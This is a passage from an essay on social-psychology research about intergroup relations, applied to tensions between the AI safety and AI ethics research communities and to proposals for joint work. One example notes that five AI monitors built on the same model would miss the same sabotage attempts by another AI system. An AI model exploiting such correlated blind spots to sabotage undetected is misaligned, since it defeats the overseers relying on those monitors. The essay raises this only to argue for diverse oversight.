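Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel pointed out in 1999 that a dual identity has its own danger. Groups inside a larger group judge each other by the larger group's standards. Natural and social scientists, for example, compare themselves as scientists. If natural scientists assume that real science means laboratory experiments and equations, they will see social scientists as bad scientists, when they might otherwise have seen them as people doing something else. They may also conclude that the natural sciences deserve more money and more space in *Nature*. Social scientists, who have their own idea of what a scientist should be, then feel cheated.

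In what Mummendey and Wenzel call ingroup projection, each subgroup takes its own distinctive traits as the standard for the larger group, so the other subgroup's differences start to look like faults.

Wenzel and colleagues describe a good deal of evidence for it. Business and psychology students rated both groups, and students in general, on 24 traits. Each group's ratings made it look more like the typical student than the other group's ratings did. Riders of choppers and sport bikes disagreed in the same way about what bikers are like. People's view of the larger group also changes with whom they compare themselves to. Germans who had compared themselves with Italians described Europeans as more orderly and punctual, while those who had compared themselves with the British described Europeans as more easygoing.

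People who consider their own group more typical tend to have worse attitudes towards the other group. In an experiment with 48 Germans, those who wrote arguments that Germans were more typically European than the British were more biased afterwards than those who argued that both were typical. The sample was small, but the result suggests that projection causes some of the dislike.

Projection was strongest among people who identified strongly with both their own group and the larger one. This complicates a merger, which relies on these people. An ethics researcher who cares about AI ethics and also believes in a joint field has the most reason to be upset when someone else defines that field.

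One group's projection can also prompt projection in another. Psychology students who identified strongly with psychology made stronger claims for their own group after hearing that economics students considered themselves the more typical students. Wenzel and colleagues also describe a Santa Claus conference where the Finnish delegates claimed to represent the only true Santa, and others wanted them excommunicated.

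This seems to contradict Hornsey and Hogg, who found the least bias when students had both identities in mind. People may fight only over larger groups whose meaning matters to both sides. Chemistry students showed strong projection when they compared themselves with biology students as fellow natural science students, but no significant projection when they compared themselves as fellow students of the University of Jena. However, this cannot be the full answer, because Hornsey and Hogg's students were all university students. Perhaps it helped that everyone knows a university needs several subjects.

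Some evidence supports that idea. When 88 people had to explain either the unity or the diversity of Europe, those who wrote about diversity claimed less strongly that Germans were more typical Europeans than Poles. Their attitudes towards Poles were no better overall, but a later study did find better attitudes towards its outgroups, Italians and the British. If the same holds for AI, a joint field would do better to describe itself as a combination of different kinds of work than to state what all its members have in common.

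### Three umbrella labels

In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They said that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies people and institutions together with the software, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In Mummendey and Wenzel's terms, they were disputing what a typical safety researcher does. We can't tell from ingroup projection whether they were right, because whether technical work is enough depends on how AI systems fail.

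Their question applies to any name for a joint field, because each name makes some methods look normal and others look like extras. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects, only in the ethics papers, and most methods for tracing how a model works internally only in the safety papers. A university that advertises a post in a joint field has to decide which of these skills are essential and which are desirable.

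Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "sociotechnical safety" as an attempt to bring social science into AI safety. Their description treats safety as the main field, as does the phrase itself, in which "safety" is the noun. A safety researcher may take the phrase to mean his usual work with some interviews added. An ethics researcher may take it to mean that the safety field has finally accepted her standards, or that her own field has been reduced to a part of safety. They could both welcome the label and then disagree about the first research plan.

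"Responsible AI" is vaguer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it as a convenient umbrella term for technical and social work to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial. Vagueness has an advantage, since Germans who believed that people disagreed about what Europeans are like claimed less strongly that Germans were typical Europeans. But large technology companies already use the phrase for their own principles and teams, often emphasizing fairness, privacy and transparency. It therefore makes audits and documentation seem more normal than research on runaway AI.

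That ought to favour ethics researchers, but many of them distrust the companies, and people can distance their own group from a larger group that has a bad name. After Germans had written about the negative sides of Europe, those who identified more with Germany saw Germans as less typically European. Safety and ethics researchers who regard "responsible AI" as public relations may each insist that the other field is doing it.

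IASEAI's wording, "safe and ethical AI", names both fields and so comes closest to a dual identity. Either word could cover both fields' concerns, since wrongful arrests are also a safety matter and preventing extinction is also an ethical one, but this is the only one of the three labels that does not place one field under the other's name.

Safety researchers' word "alignment" shows what happens when one field's vocabulary becomes the standard. Bristow and colleagues object that "misalignment" is a euphemism when biased software damages someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. The word also implies two well-defined things to line up, which hides the question of whose preferences a system should follow. An ethics researcher who has to describe discrimination as misalignment has joined the safety field on its terms. *The Psychology of Cultural Contact* describes the ethnic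 version of this as one-way assimilation, in which minorities have to conform to the mainstream before they count as full citizens.

Nobody seems to have tested how researchers react to these labels, though it would be easy. A survey could ask people from both fields to rate safety researchers, ethics researchers and "responsible AI researchers" on the same list of traits, as the business and psychology students did, with some participants randomly assigned a different label in place of "responsible AI researchers". The best label would be the one for which the two fields' descriptions of a typical member differed least.

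### Sharing problems and keeping the names

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose a way to cooperate without a common label. They distinguish bridging communities, bridging worldviews and bridging problems, and argue only for bridging problems. The communities have different priorities and funders, so uniting them may not be feasible. It may not be desirable either, because separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry. Researchers who share a problem need to agree only on what they are trying to find out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect work on shared problems to eventually bring the communities closer, but the work would be useful even if it didn't.

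To find suitable problems, they had a language model code the 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own, but did not check the coding against human judgement. The papers endorsed a risk or a remedy in 71% of 1,254 coded instances, contested it in 1.4%, and mostly accepted it with conditions in the rest. The five opportunities they draw from this coding include research on open models and on the combined behaviour of many AI systems.

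Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Safety researchers mostly study how people could misuse them. Ethics researchers also ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one paper arguing that open models protect users if a company changes its strategy, and another arguing that access can be "colonial" if it costs too much. Researchers in the two fields already argue about how much central control is justified, but they lack technical answers. A joint team could compare several ways of releasing the same model, such as publishing it at once, publishing it after a year, or giving access only to approved users. For each one, safety researchers could measure how much it helps an attacker, and ethics researchers could find out which hospitals and universities would lose access.

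The team might still disagree about how much misuse to accept in exchange for wider access. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to distinguish value conflicts like this one from disputes about facts.

The two fields have much the same worry about the collective safety of many AI systems, but only six of the papers dealt with it. Safety researchers point out that systems that are safe individually may not be safe together, and ethics researchers that systems with the same components may fail in the same way. Suppose five employers use screening software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the five programs err independently, a good applicant has a one in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five (0.1⁵). If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. The same calculation applies to five AI monitors that each miss 10% of another system's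 attempts at sabotage.

A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could write that paper together without agreeing on which example matters more. Their collaboration would also fit Hewstone and Brown's model, because each would bring a case the other knows less about.

However, projection can return in how the problem is defined. If a project on open models counts only misuse as a harm, ethics researchers have a secondary place in it, whatever the project is called. The proposal is also less useful where researchers in the two fields have incompatible goals, a case that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave aside. Working on a shared problem produces integrated research directly, but we can only hope that it also reduces hostility.

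### The case against harmony

All these models assume that better relations are good. Tamar Saguy, Dovidio and two colleagues questioned this in a 2009 study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Irony of Harmony*. They divided students into an advantaged group, which would hand out course credits at the end, and a disadvantaged group, which would not. The groups first talked about either what they had in common or how they differed.

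After talking about what they had in common, the disadvantaged students liked the other group more, paid less attention to the inequality and expected a fairer share of the credits. They didn't get a fairer share, because the advantaged students favoured their own group whichever conversation they'd had.

Saguy and her colleagues then surveyed Arabs in Israel. Those with more Jewish friends had better attitudes towards Jews, were more likely to consider them fair and gave less support to social change. The survey can't show that the friendships caused this, since people who wanted less change may have made Jewish friends more easily. *Let Them Eat Harmony*, a review of similar research, also warns that such interventions may lead disadvantaged people to underestimate the injustice their group suffers.

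In a particular workplace, it may be obvious which AI community is disadvantaged. Suppose the head of safety at an AI company divides the computing budget between her own team and a small ethics team. After a year of friendly lunches, the ethics researchers may trust her to be fair and stop pressing for a guaranteed share. Saguy's results with students suggest that the lunches would change the ethics team's expectations more than its share of the budget.

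The people with the most at stake may not belong to either community. Workers who label training data and people wrongly accused because of biased software depend on researchers who are willing to be unpleasant on their behalf. These people are harmed if safety and ethics researchers avoid certain subjects to keep the peace with each other.

Some of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures fit this concern. They used a model to identify papers that critically examine concepts and narratives about AI, such as the claim that its progress is inevitable. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 9 did so, compared with only 3 of the 72 that combine the fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions. Politeness may indeed reduce criticism, although 14 of the 59 bridging papers, which engage with the other field constructively, also contained such criticism. The difference between the confrontational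 papers and the 72 is partly a result of how the papers were sorted, because a paper that never discusses the other field's positions has less occasion to criticise anything.

Friendship could also make the two fields too similar. As with the five monitors, researchers with the same training and methods will tend to miss the same problems. An ethics researcher who interviews benefit claimants may find a fault that no laboratory test would reveal. If joint funding gradually led her to run laboratory tests instead, the fault would go unnoticed, however well the two fields got on.

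These are good reasons to keep the criticism and the differences, but not the contempt. Criticism does little good unless its targets listen. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers have complained that safety researchers come mostly from a few elite universities and similar backgrounds, and so overlook problems that other people would notice. Safety researchers could act on that complaint, for instance by changing whom they hire, but they are less likely to if it comes with the claim that their concerns are a fetish.

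Some safety researchers worry that working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. This is partly an argument about priorities, but someone who has spent ten years documenting those harms will mostly hear an insult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can be productive when it reveals whose evidence counts and who decides which work is serious. They also warn that it can lead to personal attacks, or to dismissing ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers".

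Saguy and her colleagues suggested meetings that cover both what the groups share and what is unequal between them. They did not recommend less contact. They had not tested this approach, because the students in their study discussed only one topic or the other. For AI researchers, it would mean that a workshop on open models also has a session on who receives grants and computing time, attended by the people who allocate them.
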